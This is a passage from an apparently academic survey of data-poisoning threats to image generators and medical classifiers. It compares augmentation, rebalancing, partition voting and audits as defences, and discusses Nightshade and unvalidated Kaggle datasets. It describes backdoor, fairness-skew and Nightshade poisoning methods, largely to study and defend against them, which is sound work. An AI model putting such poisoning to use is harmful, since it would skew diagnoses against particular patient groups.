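Luo and colleagues measured losses relative to a clean generator, which isolates the poison's effect, but they report no result for the receiver's real images alone. They found that a third of the fairness loss remains when half the images are real, but without that result, this does not show whether the receiver would have done better without the generator. No study described so far reports results for all three training sets along with a gap between demographic groups.

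## Tests of augmentation, rebalancing and auditing as remedies

A clinic that cannot rule out poison in its training images can augment them, rebalance them, or audit them for skew. Researchers have mostly tested augmentation, usually against backdoors or attacks on single images, and in datasets far larger than a clinic's. Fairness poisoning works differently, so a remedy that stops a backdoor may not reduce a skew.

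### How mixup and CutMix work

Flips and crops change one image at a time, whereas mixup blends two. It averages both the pixels x and the labels y, with weights λ and 1 − λ:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2$$

With λ = 0.7, mixup combines 70% of a ship image's pixel values with 30% of a dog image's and labels the result 70% ship and 30% dog. CutMix instead pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and divides the label by area. A rectangle half as wide and half as tall as the image covers a quarter of it, so the label is 75% the original image's class and 25% the pasted image's class.

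Developers use both methods to improve accuracy, but the methods may also hinder poisoning. Many attacks rely on the network learning a small exception around a few images, and blending those images with clean ones makes the exception harder to learn.

### Tests against backdoors

Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested this idea on CIFAR-10. They put a 4-by-4-pixel patch on images of one class, trained a network, and measured how often it classified patched images from another class as the first class. Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, repeated the test with 20 runs per figure instead of four. The table gives these backdoor success rates. Its last column gives accuracy on clean images in the 2021 test when the whole class carried the patch.

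| Training | 10% of class patched: 2020 | 10% of class patched: 2021 | Whole class patched: 2020 | Whole class patched: 2021 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 57% | 45.6% | 100% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Mixup | 42% | 23.9% | 100% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| CutMix | 23% | 7.0% | 36% | 14.1% | 94.2% |

Mixup failed completely when every image in the target class carried the patch. The patch's strength in a blended image then equals the target class's weight in the label, so the network can predict the label from the patch alone. CutMix breaks this link because the pasted rectangle often covers the patch but leaves most of the object visible. The label still includes the target class, so the network has to learn what the object looks like. This also explains why CutMix raised clean accuracy by 9 percentage points.

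Two methods that try to find and remove poisoned images did not help when 10% of the class was patched, and the attack still succeeded 44% and 48% of the time. CutMix reduced the success rates of two subtler backdoors from 60% and 65% without a defence to 10% and 15%, respectively.

### Tests against attacks on single images

The 2020 study also tested an attack that alters 1% of the training images but keeps their labels correct, so that the network misclassifies one chosen image. The second column gives results for an attacker who knew the victim's defence and prepared for it. Cutout blacks out part of each image, and MaxUp trains on the hardest of several altered versions of each image.

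| Training | Attack success | Success when the attacker prepared for the defence | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Mixup of two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

The attack still succeeded 90% of the time against flips and crops, the transformations most developers already use. The two strongest defences lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points, which does not fit the title's claim of no trade-off, although two-image mixup and CutMix lowered it by less than one point. Each figure comes from about 20 trials, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, and the ranking in the middle of the table is uncertain.

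Borgnia and colleagues also proved that the 2021 method, which adds random noise to the mixed images, is differentially private. Adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means that each record has less influence. Mixing k images reduces ε to at most 1/k of its value with noise alone.

The differential privacy guarantee weakens quickly as the number of altered records grows, because m altered records can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^(mε). With ε = 0.1, that factor is 2.7 for ten records and about 22,000 for a hundred. Such a guarantee would offer no protection in the CelebA experiment at α = 0.5, where the sharer chose 3,000 of the generator's 6,000 training images.

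### Later attacks that survive augmentation

Later work gives mixed results. Some of it concerns accuracy poisoning used for protection, in which image owners add small perturbations so that nobody can train a useful model on their images. *ARMOR* (2025) reports that augmentation often makes such images usable again. With some earlier perturbations, test accuracy sometimes stayed below 30%, but stronger augmentations such as PuzzleMix raised it above 40% and in some cases above 60%. The paper's own perturbation kept accuracy below 30%, and mostly below 20%, under every augmentation tested. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026), a survey, states that strong augmentation can defeat poisoning, but also cites a claim that one family of perturbations resists CutMix, cutout and mixup.

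Backdoor designers have adapted as well. *A Robust Attack* (Li, 2025) describes a trigger that is made from a shifted copy of the image itself and survives rotation and cropping. Generative augmentation is no more reliable as a defence. Xiang and colleagues designed a backdoor to survive it, with a near-perfect success rate on versions of CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The success rate was 40% on photographs of 196 car models, which they attribute to the large number of classes.

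*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) addresses a case closer to data scarcity, where a developer has a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones that may contain a trigger. Blurring the images and changing the training objective cut backdoor success from 90% to 1%, but lowered accuracy on clean images. The researchers then blended the unlabelled images with labelled ones. As in the CIFAR-10 tests, the trigger survived blending, but it appeared in images of every class, so it no longer indicated a particular class.

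### Defences that split the data and vote

The defences discussed so far may fail against a new attack. Deep Partition Aggregation, the majority vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, gives a guarantee for each prediction instead. A fixed rule (a hash function) assigns each image to its part. If v₁ models vote for the winning class and v₂ for the runner-up, the prediction cannot change unless the attacker adds or removes more than

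$$\left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

images. Here t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With 50 models split 35 to 15, the prediction is safe against 10 changes, or 9 if ties go to the runner-up. Relabelling an image counts as two changes, because it removes one sample and inserts another.

Splitting the training data into more parts gives more models to vote, but each model has less data and makes more mistakes. Augmentation eases this trade-off. Wang and colleagues applied ready-made sets of image transformations to CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. With these, models needed only half as much data to match the original models' accuracy on CIFAR-10, and only a quarter to a third as much on GTSRB.

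The researchers could therefore use more parts without losing accuracy. The defence tolerated roughly twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB. They credit augmentation alone, but they also trained the new models in smaller batches and for three to five times as many passes through the data, which may account for some of the gain.

Such a guarantee also limits how much poisoning can affect group fairness, although Wang and colleagues do not discuss this. Suppose that, for a given number of changes, the defence cannot guarantee a fraction u₀ of the predictions in one group and u₁ in the other. The groups' rates of positive predictions can move by at most u₀ and u₁, so the demographic parity gap can change by at most u₀ + u₁. If the unguaranteed fractions are 10% in the majority and 30% in the minority, the gap can change by at most 0.40. A clinic could calculate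 this limit without an unpoisoned model, because the guarantee covers every training set within the given number of changes, including the clean one.

This method is hard to apply to small datasets. Splitting CIFAR-10 into 50 parts gives each model 1,000 images, but splitting a clinic's 400 photographs the same way gives each model eight. Generated images would enlarge each part, but if they all come from a poisoned generator, every part contains the same skew and the models give the same wrong answer.

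### Why transformed copies keep the skew

Ordinary augmentation does not change the proportions that fairness poisoning relies on. In the next table, a training set of 100 images has a strong association between group and label, and the developer adds a mirror image of each image.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 40 | 80 |
| Group A, negative | 10 | 20 |
| Group B, positive | 10 | 20 |
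| Group B, negative | 40 | 80 |
| Positive share in group A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Positive share in group B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Label gap | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Any transformation that multiplies all four counts by the same number leaves the gap at 0.6.

Mixup preserves the association too, although it blends the groups as well as the labels. Code the two groups as S = 0 and S = 1. The label gap δ is then the slope of the line that best predicts the label from the group, which is the covariance of S and Y divided by the variance of S. Blending two randomly chosen images multiplies both by the same factor:

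$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde{S},\tilde{Y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{S})} = \frac{\left(\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\right)\mathrm{Cov}(S,Y)}{\left(\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\right)\mathrm{Var}(S)} = \delta$$

Images that are 70% from group A and 30% from group B therefore have an average label equal to 70% of group A's rate plus 30% of group B's rate. The argument holds approximately for CutMix if the visible signs of group membership are spread across the image.

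Augmentation can still help indirectly by making the classifier more accurate. In the simple model of doubtful faces, with a label gap of 0.5, the demographic parity gap falls from 0.36 at 80% attainable accuracy to 0.25 at 85% and 0.15 at 90%. A transformation that hides the group, for example by removing colour where colour reveals it, would address the problem more directly. Zheng and colleagues did something similar by removing information about sex and age from image embeddings.

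### Changing the counts

Rebalancing changes the four counts. For the set of 40, 10, 10 and 40, a developer could discard images until each combination has 10, which leaves 40 of the 100 images. Weighting keeps all 100 but counts each image in the small combinations four times as heavily as one in the large combinations, which makes the set about as informative as 64 equally weighted images. The developer could also generate 30 more images for each small combination, for a total of 160.

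Balancing the counts removes the label gap when every label is correct, as in the sharer's attack, but it does not repair wrong labels. If a group has 50 ill and 50 healthy patients and an attacker marks 25 of the ill ones as healthy, the group has 25 positive labels and 75 negative ones. Weighting can balance the two classes, but a third of the "healthy" images still show ill patients.

Rebalancing also requires knowing each image's group. For generated images, developers usually rely on an attribute classifier, a program that guesses the group from the image, and its mistakes leave part of the skew in place. The table shows the result when the developer balances the example by guessed group, assuming that the classifier has the same error rate in every combination.

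| Attribute classifier's error rate | Label gap after rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.28 |

With an error rate of 10%, nearly half of the original gap of 0.6 remains, even though the developer sees perfectly balanced counts. At that rate, many of the images in the small combinations are misclassified members of the large ones, and weighting increases their influence.

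### Pretraining on balanced synthetic images

Topping up small combinations with generated images can also teach a classifier to rely on whether an image is generated. In the example, all the generated images of group A are negative and all those of group B are positive, so a classifier that can recognise generated images could learn that rule instead of the task. In *From Fake to Real*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) prove that if real and synthetic images differ in distribution, no way of adding synthetic images to a biased dataset makes the label independent of group and source taken together.

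Two-stage training uses the synthetic and real images separately, training the classifier first on a balanced synthetic set from Stable Diffusion and then on the biased real images. Experiments compared this with pooling the real images and a balanced synthetic set, using three datasets altered so that the majority group supplied between 90% and 99.9% of each class. Averaged over all settings, worst-group accuracy was 70.3% with two-stage training and 52.6% with pooling.

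Worst-group accuracy depended on the order of the training stages and on whether the synthetic images were balanced. On a dataset of animals, it was 72.6% when the synthetic stage came first and 59.6% when it came second. On faces labelled as smiling or not, it was 58.9% with real images only and 82.3% after pretraining on balanced synthetic images. When the synthetic images copied the bias of the real ones, it was 69.6%, less than half the improvement.

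Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, change both stages. They fine-tune Stable Diffusion on the images of each group, generate 5,000 images per group and keep the best three quarters. After pretraining on these, they retrain only the network's last layer on the real images, because retraining the whole network might bring the bias back. The table gives worst-group accuracy for their best overall method and for a standard method that uses no synthetic images and gives extra weight to the group with the highest error. In the "severe" rows, 99.9% of the real images follow the biased pattern.

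| Dataset | Real images only | Extra weight on the worst group | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 63.7% | 91.4% | 88.1% |
| Birds, severe | 29.0% | 23.5% | 84.2% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 47.8% | 88.9% | 84.1% |
| CelebA, severe | 31.7% | 27.2% | 81.8% |
| UTKFace, sex | 74.3% | 81.6% | 76.0% |
| UTKFace, severe | 31.0% | 30.5% | 60.5% |

Weighting was better than synthetic pretraining when the real data contained enough minority images to weight, and far worse when they did not. Pooling the real images with the balanced synthetic ones helped little on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 48.3%.

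In their main method, Basu and colleagues used all the real images for the last layer and sampled the classes, but not the groups, equally often. When they cut every group to the size of the smallest, worst-group accuracy fell on all three datasets, by about one point or less on the birds and CelebA and by 5.8 points on UTKFace. The smallest UTKFace group has 103 images, so balancing reduced about 7,400 images to 412, roughly the size of the clinic's collection.

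Neither study included an attacker. In both, the real data were biased and the generator supplied the balance, whereas with a poisoned generator the synthetic images would be biased and the real data would have to supply the balance. The studies therefore leave open whether the generator's skew would survive the second stage, when the classifier trains on real images. On CelebA, Basu and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.9% before that stage, which added only 0.2 points. If the classifier learns nearly everything from the generator's images, it probably also learns their skew.

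Earlier work cited by Basu and colleagues gives some reason to expect the second stage to help. In that work, a network trained on biased data became fairer after its last layer was retrained on a small balanced set. This is closer to the clinic's position if its own images are balanced and number more than a handful per group.

A clinic could also generate equal numbers of images for each combination of group and label, if the generator allows both to be specified. This would override skewed proportions, but the images may not match what was specified. When the real data contained almost no female children, many of the images that Basu and colleagues generated for that group were unusable. Some were in black and white, and others showed boys. Unmodified Stable Diffusion put water in more than half of the pictures when prompted for waterbirds on land.

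### Expanding a small trusted set

*De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses generated images to detect poison. The defence assumes that the developer can trust a fifth of the training data. A GAN learns from this trusted part and generates enough new samples to match the full dataset in size. A second GAN then learns from the expanded set. The part of this GAN that separates real samples from generated ones scores every untrusted sample, and the defence discards those that score more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average for the expanded set.

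Unlike the rebalancing methods, this defence was tested against attacks. Chen and colleagues used four kinds, including label flipping and an attack with correctly labelled images, on data ranging from CIFAR-10 to house prices. The defence separated poisoned from clean samples with an average accuracy above 0.9.

The tests do not cover the sharer's attack, and there is little reason to expect the defence to work against it. The defence flags individually unusual samples, but every record the sharer selects is genuine and correctly labelled. The GAN would also have much less training data in a clinic, where a fifth of the collection is 80 images, compared with 10,000 for CIFAR-10.

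The filter might even create a gap between groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, the threshold discards about 2.5% of clean samples. The detector may score images from a group that is rare in the trusted set as unusual, and if that group's scores are one standard deviation lower on average, the filter would discard about 17% of its clean images. Chen and colleagues measured how well the filter works overall, so their main results would not show this gap.

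### Checking the generated images

Auditing group proportions is better suited to detecting a skew that no single image reveals. Luo and colleagues suggest that the receiver run an attribute classifier on a sample of generated images and count how many show each group. They use either a classifier trained on labelled images or CLIP, a public model that matches images with text descriptions. CLIP recognised the attributes they tested with more than 90% accuracy, but they warn that it may do badly on specialised material such as medical images.

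Their bound on the error of such an estimate comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of independent observations is likely to be from its true value. Let r be the true share of the group in the generator's output, r̂ the estimate, m the number of images counted and ε_d the attribute classifier's error rate. For any allowance ε,

$$P\left(|\hat{r} - r| \ge \epsilon + \epsilon_d\right) \le 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$$

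With 150 images, an error rate of 0.1 and an allowance of 0.1, the right-hand side is 2e⁻³, or just under 0.1, so the estimate is within 0.2 of the true share with a probability of at least 0.9. Counting 600 images would halve the allowance to 0.05 at the same probability, but the ε_d term would stay at 0.1 regardless of the number of images.

The bound assumes that the attribute classifier's mistakes cancel out on average, which is often false. Luo and colleagues give the example of a classifier that missed 20% of younger people and mistook 10% of older people for younger ones. If the true share of younger people was 0.9, it reported 0.73. A clinic that knows both error rates can correct the figure:

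$$r = \frac{\hat{r} - FPR}{TPR - FPR} = \frac{0.73 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.90$$

Here TPR and FPR are the attribute classifier's true and false positive rates for the group. The clinic would have to measure them on images like the generated ones, because the classifier's error rates on ordinary photographs may be different.

### Counting within each class

An audit that counts only each group's overall share would miss both the sharer's attack and associative poisoning. The receiver can detect the association only by counting women separately among smiling and unsmiling faces. The table uses the idealised version of the sharer's attack with α = 0.5, and its last column shows the results an attribute classifier would give if it misclassified 10% of each sex.

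| Share of women among | Clean generator | Poisoned generator | Poisoned, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Smiling faces | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Unsmiling faces | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The overall share is the average of the two class shares, so a rise in one cancels a fall in the other. Luo and colleagues' estimator works within a single class, but they do not specify in describing the audit that the receiver should check each class.

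Scarcity does not limit this audit, because the clinic can generate as many images as it likes. Suppose α is only 0.1, so women make up 55% of smiling faces and 45% of unsmiling ones. The same classifier would label 54% and 46% as women, a difference of 0.08. With 150 images per class, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 0.11, too large for the audit to detect it. With 2,000 per class, the margin falls to about 0.03, which is small enough.

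The audit can show that 70% of the generated patients with a diagnosis are women, but the clinic needs outside evidence to decide whether that is a fault or a real difference in illness rates. The clinic must also choose the right groups to check. A count by sex would miss a skew that affects only young women if an opposite skew among older women offsets it.

Luo and colleagues suggest an audit, followed by re-sampling the generated images to restore the balance. They report no test of either step against their own poisoning attack, so the fairness loss that would remain is unknown. The earlier calculation suggests this loss would depend heavily on the attribute classifier's accuracy.

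### Checking the trained classifier

A clinic can also skip the training images and measure the classifier's demographic parity gap on its own test patients. Here scarcity does set a limit. If the test set has n patients per group and the classifier flags about half of each, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}+\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

For n = 100, the margin is 0.14, more than the fairness loss of about 0.10 that remained in the CelebA experiment when half of the receiver's training images were real. The table shows how the margin and the chance of detecting a true gap of 0.10 change with test set size.

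| Test patients per group | 95% margin of error | Chance of detecting a gap of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.14 | 29% |
| 200 | 0.10 | 52% |
| 400 | 0.07 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 99% |

A reliable test therefore needs about 800 labelled patients, twice the clinic's collection. Holding out 200 of its 400 photographs would halve the real training data, and the test would still miss the gap seven times out of ten. The estimate is less precise when the minority group is small, because most of the error comes from the smaller group. With 360 majority patients and 40 minority patients, the margin of error is 0.16 even though the test set has 400 people. For the equalized odds gap, the margin of error on a single rate difference can reach 0.20 with 50 ill and 50 healthy patients per group.

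The clinic can measure the change in the gap more precisely with the same patients by testing two classifiers on them, one trained on its real images alone and one trained on real and generated images together. Only patients whom the two classify differently add noise to the comparison. If the classifiers disagree on 10% of each group, the 95% margin on the change in the gap is about 0.09 with 100 patients per group, just small enough to detect a change of 0.10. Even unpoisoned generated images could cause some of that change.

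## Evidence from datasets in actual use

In the experiments, the researchers knew how many training images were generated or poisoned because they had added those images themselves. Anyone studying a dataset in actual use has to estimate those numbers by running a detector (a program that judges whether an image is generated), asking people to inspect the images, or relying on the labels that uploaders supply. The error in each method can be as large as the share it is meant to measure.

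### Generated images on the web

Two studies counted generated images on social media. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) used a detector on images in election posts on X. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), annotators labelled the top 30 search results on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) looked for entries tagged as synthetic on the data-sharing platforms Hugging Face and Zenodo. For comparison, the table includes a count of generated text from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which sampled more than 5 million webpages.

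| Where | What the study counted | Share generated | How the study identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, election posts | Images | 12.33% | Detector |
| TikTok, top search results | Posts | About 25% | Annotators |
| Instagram, top search results | Posts | About 4.9% | Annotators |
| Hugging Face | Entries of any kind | 0.46% | Tags |
| Zenodo | Entries of any kind | 1.84% | Tags |
| Webpages, August 2026 | Pages containing generated text | Nearly 25% | Detector |

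These shares are hard to compare. A TikTok post counts as generated even if it mixes generated and ordinary footage, as about a third did in the first round of collection (60 of 183). The Hugging Face and Zenodo figures are probably too low because uploaders did not tag synthetic content consistently.

None of the figures measures the share of generated images in a web-scale training collection. The evidence on such collections is indirect and comes from developers' efforts to remove generated images. The Chinese company Tencent started from more than 10 billion raw images to train its image generator HunyuanImage 3.0. According to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), the company used a detector on individual images and also discarded every image from sources with a high proportion of generated content. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) explains why whole sources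 are discarded, which is that detectors that judge one image at a time miss some of the generated images in heavily contaminated sources. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) states that even a small fraction of generated images in the training data gave the generator's output a "plastic" or "greasy" texture.

For a clinic training a classifier, this kind of contamination mostly means that the real share ρ is lower than it seems. Suppose the clinic combines 400 of its own photographs with 400 from the web and 800 generated images. It would put ρ at 0.50, but if a quarter of the web photographs are themselves generated, the true value is 0.44. By the linear dilution formula, a label gap of 0.4 in the generated images would shrink to 0.225 instead of 0.20, provided the generated web images carry the same gap. The difference is small, so contamination at the rates in the table would matter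 much less than a skew in the clinic's chosen generator.

### How far to trust the counts

The correction used earlier for attribute classifiers also applies to detectors. If the detector behind the 12.33% measured on X catches 80% of generated images, the true share depends on how many real images it wrongly flags. The true share is about 14% if it flags 1% of them, about 10% if it flags 5%, and about 3% if it flags 10%.

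Detectors are also getting worse at catching new generated images. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested ready-made detectors on about 21,700 images from 2023 to 2025, half of them generated and half real photographs posted with misleading captions. Every detector's true positive rate fell over the period, while false positive rates stayed fairly stable. As a result, the measured share of generated images in a dataset can stay flat while the true share rises. If the true share rose from 10% to 15% while the true positive rate fell from 90% to 60%, with a false positive rate of 5% throughout, the measured share would go from 13.5% to 13.3%.

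People do no better on difficult images. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants each judged 20 images from a set of 120 hard cases and were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The annotators who labelled TikTok posts may have had more evidence, such as captions and the rest of the account, but they could not decide every case. For Spain, the TikTok study reports 55 generated posts among 240, which is 23%, but gives the share as 26.31%. That percentage matches 55 out of 209, so the annotators may have excluded 31 posts they were unsure about.

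### Nightshade

The best-known poisoned images outside the laboratory come from artists. Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, computer scientists at the University of Chicago, lead the group that built Nightshade, a free program that changes an image in ways people barely notice but that mislead a text-to-image model in training. In a 2024 episode of the university's podcast, Big Brains, Zhao gave the example of a photograph of a cow in a pasture that, once treated, looks to the model like a 1960s car in a pasture. After training on 100 or 200 such images, the model generates a car when a user asks for a cow.

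That is tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of images that such models train on, but only the images captioned "cow" dilute the poison, as with the marked images in the generator experiments. Zhao also says that once users have poisoned about 500 prompts, the whole model degrades until it produces little but random pixels.

"Nightshade's goal is not to break models," the researchers wrote, "but to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" (quoted in MediaNama, 2024). If developers have to find and remove treated images, buying licences may become cheaper. Glaze, an older program from the same group, disguises only an artist's style and is meant to stop others from imitating it.

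Downloads give a rough idea of uptake. Zhao told Scientific American, in *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*, that hundreds of thousands of people had downloaded Nightshade. In 2025 the University of Cambridge put combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at almost nine million. University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* gives almost seven million for Glaze alone, which would leave about two million for Nightshade, though the figures may be from different dates. Downloads don't measure how many treated images are online or how many ended up in a training set. Treating a single image can take hours, which probably limits the number of treated images.

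There is little evidence that poisoning has harmed any deployed model. When asked on the podcast how AI companies had reacted, Zhao said that those he had spoken to were in general "not terribly happy" but that many employees privately supported the work. He named no model that Nightshade had damaged. Scientific American says only that developers may face extra costs, and quotes Gautam Kamath, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, as saying that these are "not future-proof tools".

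Outsiders can hardly check what data image generators were trained on, because developers disclose less than they used to. Stability AI stated that it trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION, a public collection of links to images with captions. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that for a 2024 version, the company mentions only "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". Several of the experiments described earlier adapted some version of Stable Diffusion to faces, birds or X-rays. A clinic that adapted the 2024 version to its own images would be unable to find out what earlier data the model was trained on.

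Developers who look for Nightshade can probably detect it. Researchers at Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio built LightShed, which recognised treated images with 99.98% accuracy and removed the alteration. They published it to warn artists that the protection is weaker than many believe. LightShed learns from publicly available examples of treated images, so it would not help against a poisoning method that was kept secret.

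Zhao has told an audience that Nightshade does not interfere with classifiers at all. That may be true of classifiers trained on the treated images. It would not hold for a classifier trained on the output of an affected generator, which would receive pictures of cars labelled as cows. This is a form of label flipping that anyone would notice after looking at a few of the pictures.

### Medical images of doubtful origin

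Some medical researchers have trained classifiers on public images whose source they had not checked. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Cliff Dominy, 2026) describes one case. Someone collected unverified photographs of children from autism-related websites and uploaded them to Kaggle, a data-sharing platform, to train a model to detect autism from faces. By December 2025, more than 90 published papers had used the images. Journals have since retracted at least ten of the papers.

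A paper published in *Scientific Reports* in December 2025 proposed a model for detecting strokes in real time. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, and his doctoral student Alexander Gibson found that it relied on a collection of photographs of supposed stroke patients. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, the uploader claimed that the collection held 1,024 images of different patients, but it contained repeated photographs of Sylvester Stallone, George Clooney and other celebrities, as well as children and infants. Many of the genuine patients had Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by a stroke.

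Barnett told Kaggle that the collection was scientific nonsense, but Kaggle did not remove it until months later, in 2026, after a Canadian dental journal complained about copyright (Retraction Watch, *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, 2026). Barnett had matched four of the photographs to an article in that journal and alerted its staff. *Scientific Reports* retracted the stroke paper on June 29, but at least two other papers published that year use the same images.

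Barnett and Gibson also traced two tables of patient data on Kaggle, one on stroke and one on diabetes, to 124 published papers. The tables contained thousands of duplicate patients and very few missing values, which is unlikely in real records. At least two of the models built from these data have public websites, and one research team wrote that it was deploying its model in a local heart clinic. When critics questioned one paper, an author replied by citing 25 other papers that had used the same data.

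A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the platform relies on users to report where data come from. The spokesperson said that sharing synthetic data there is "entirely legitimate", but that such data are not meant to be primary evidence for medical decisions. Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024), in *Copycats*, examined a wider set of medical imaging datasets on Kaggle and Hugging Face and found that they lack the quality control and documentation that medical work needs.

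Nothing suggests that any of these uploaders meant to harm a model. Barnett suspects more ordinary motives, such as earning the badges that Kaggle awards for popular datasets. But an outsider who wanted to poison a medical classifier would need researchers to use a stranger's images without checking them, as happened in more than 90 papers in the autism case alone.

The careless collections were also easier to expose than a deliberate attack would be. Barnett and Gibson recognised film stars and ran reverse image searches, which find earlier copies of a photograph. Such a search would find no earlier copy of a newly generated face. Duplicate checks would not expose the sharer's attack either, because its records are all genuine.

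Careless data collection can also harm one group more than another. If the stroke folder contained infants and the folder of healthy faces did not, a classifier could learn to label any infant as a stroke patient. The retraction notices that Retraction Watch quotes concern provenance, ethical oversight and unconfirmed diagnoses, not errors in particular groups of patients.

### Why fairness poisoning could stay hidden

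None of these episodes was a case of fairness poisoning, but that is weak evidence that it is rare, because cases are hard to confirm. A clinic would have to compare its classifier's results between groups, which a developer who did not notice Sylvester Stallone in the dataset is unlikely to have done. The test set would have to be large enough to show any gap. Someone would then have to trace the gap to the generator and rule out real differences in illness rates, the clinic's own images and the ordinary side effects of synthetic data.

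As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20% of clinics compare groups, 29% of those detect the gap (the chance calculated earlier for a gap of 0.10 and 100 patients per group), and 10% of the clinics that detect it trace the cause. A clinic using a poisoned generator would then have a 0.58% chance of producing a confirmed case. The chance of having no confirmed case at all would be 94% if ten clinics used poisoned generators and 56% if a hundred did.

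Proving intent would be even harder, because a hospital might skew its selection of records by accident, for example by training its generator on the patients of one department. The generated images would look the same whether the skew was accidental or deliberate. An investigator would need the hospital's full records and some account of how it chose which ones to use. By contrast, the public learned of Nightshade because its makers announced it and wanted developers to know.

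### Legal duties

As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act addresses both skew and poisoning in training data. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, to examine them for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to consider where they came from. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent and detect attempts to manipulate the training data. These duties take effect later than most of the Act.

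The legal position of someone who poisons data is less clear. An article reposted on SoylentNews suggests that criminal penalties may apply under US or UK computer misuse laws, and that interfering with a model probably breaches the AI company's terms of service. Those laws deal with tampering, and would probably not cover a hospital that trained a generator on a skewed selection of its own records.

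Some researchers want journals to enforce checks instead. Felix Ritchie, whose "Five Safes" framework for access to sensitive data is now part of Australian law, told Dominy that there should be a register of validated datasets and that journals should not publish papers that use anything else. Under the framework, an independent person validates the data and tracks every change. Validating each record would have caught the celebrities. To catch a skewed selection, the validator would also have to compare the records used to build a generator with those the hospital left out, but hospitals share generators largely because they cannot let outsiders see the records.
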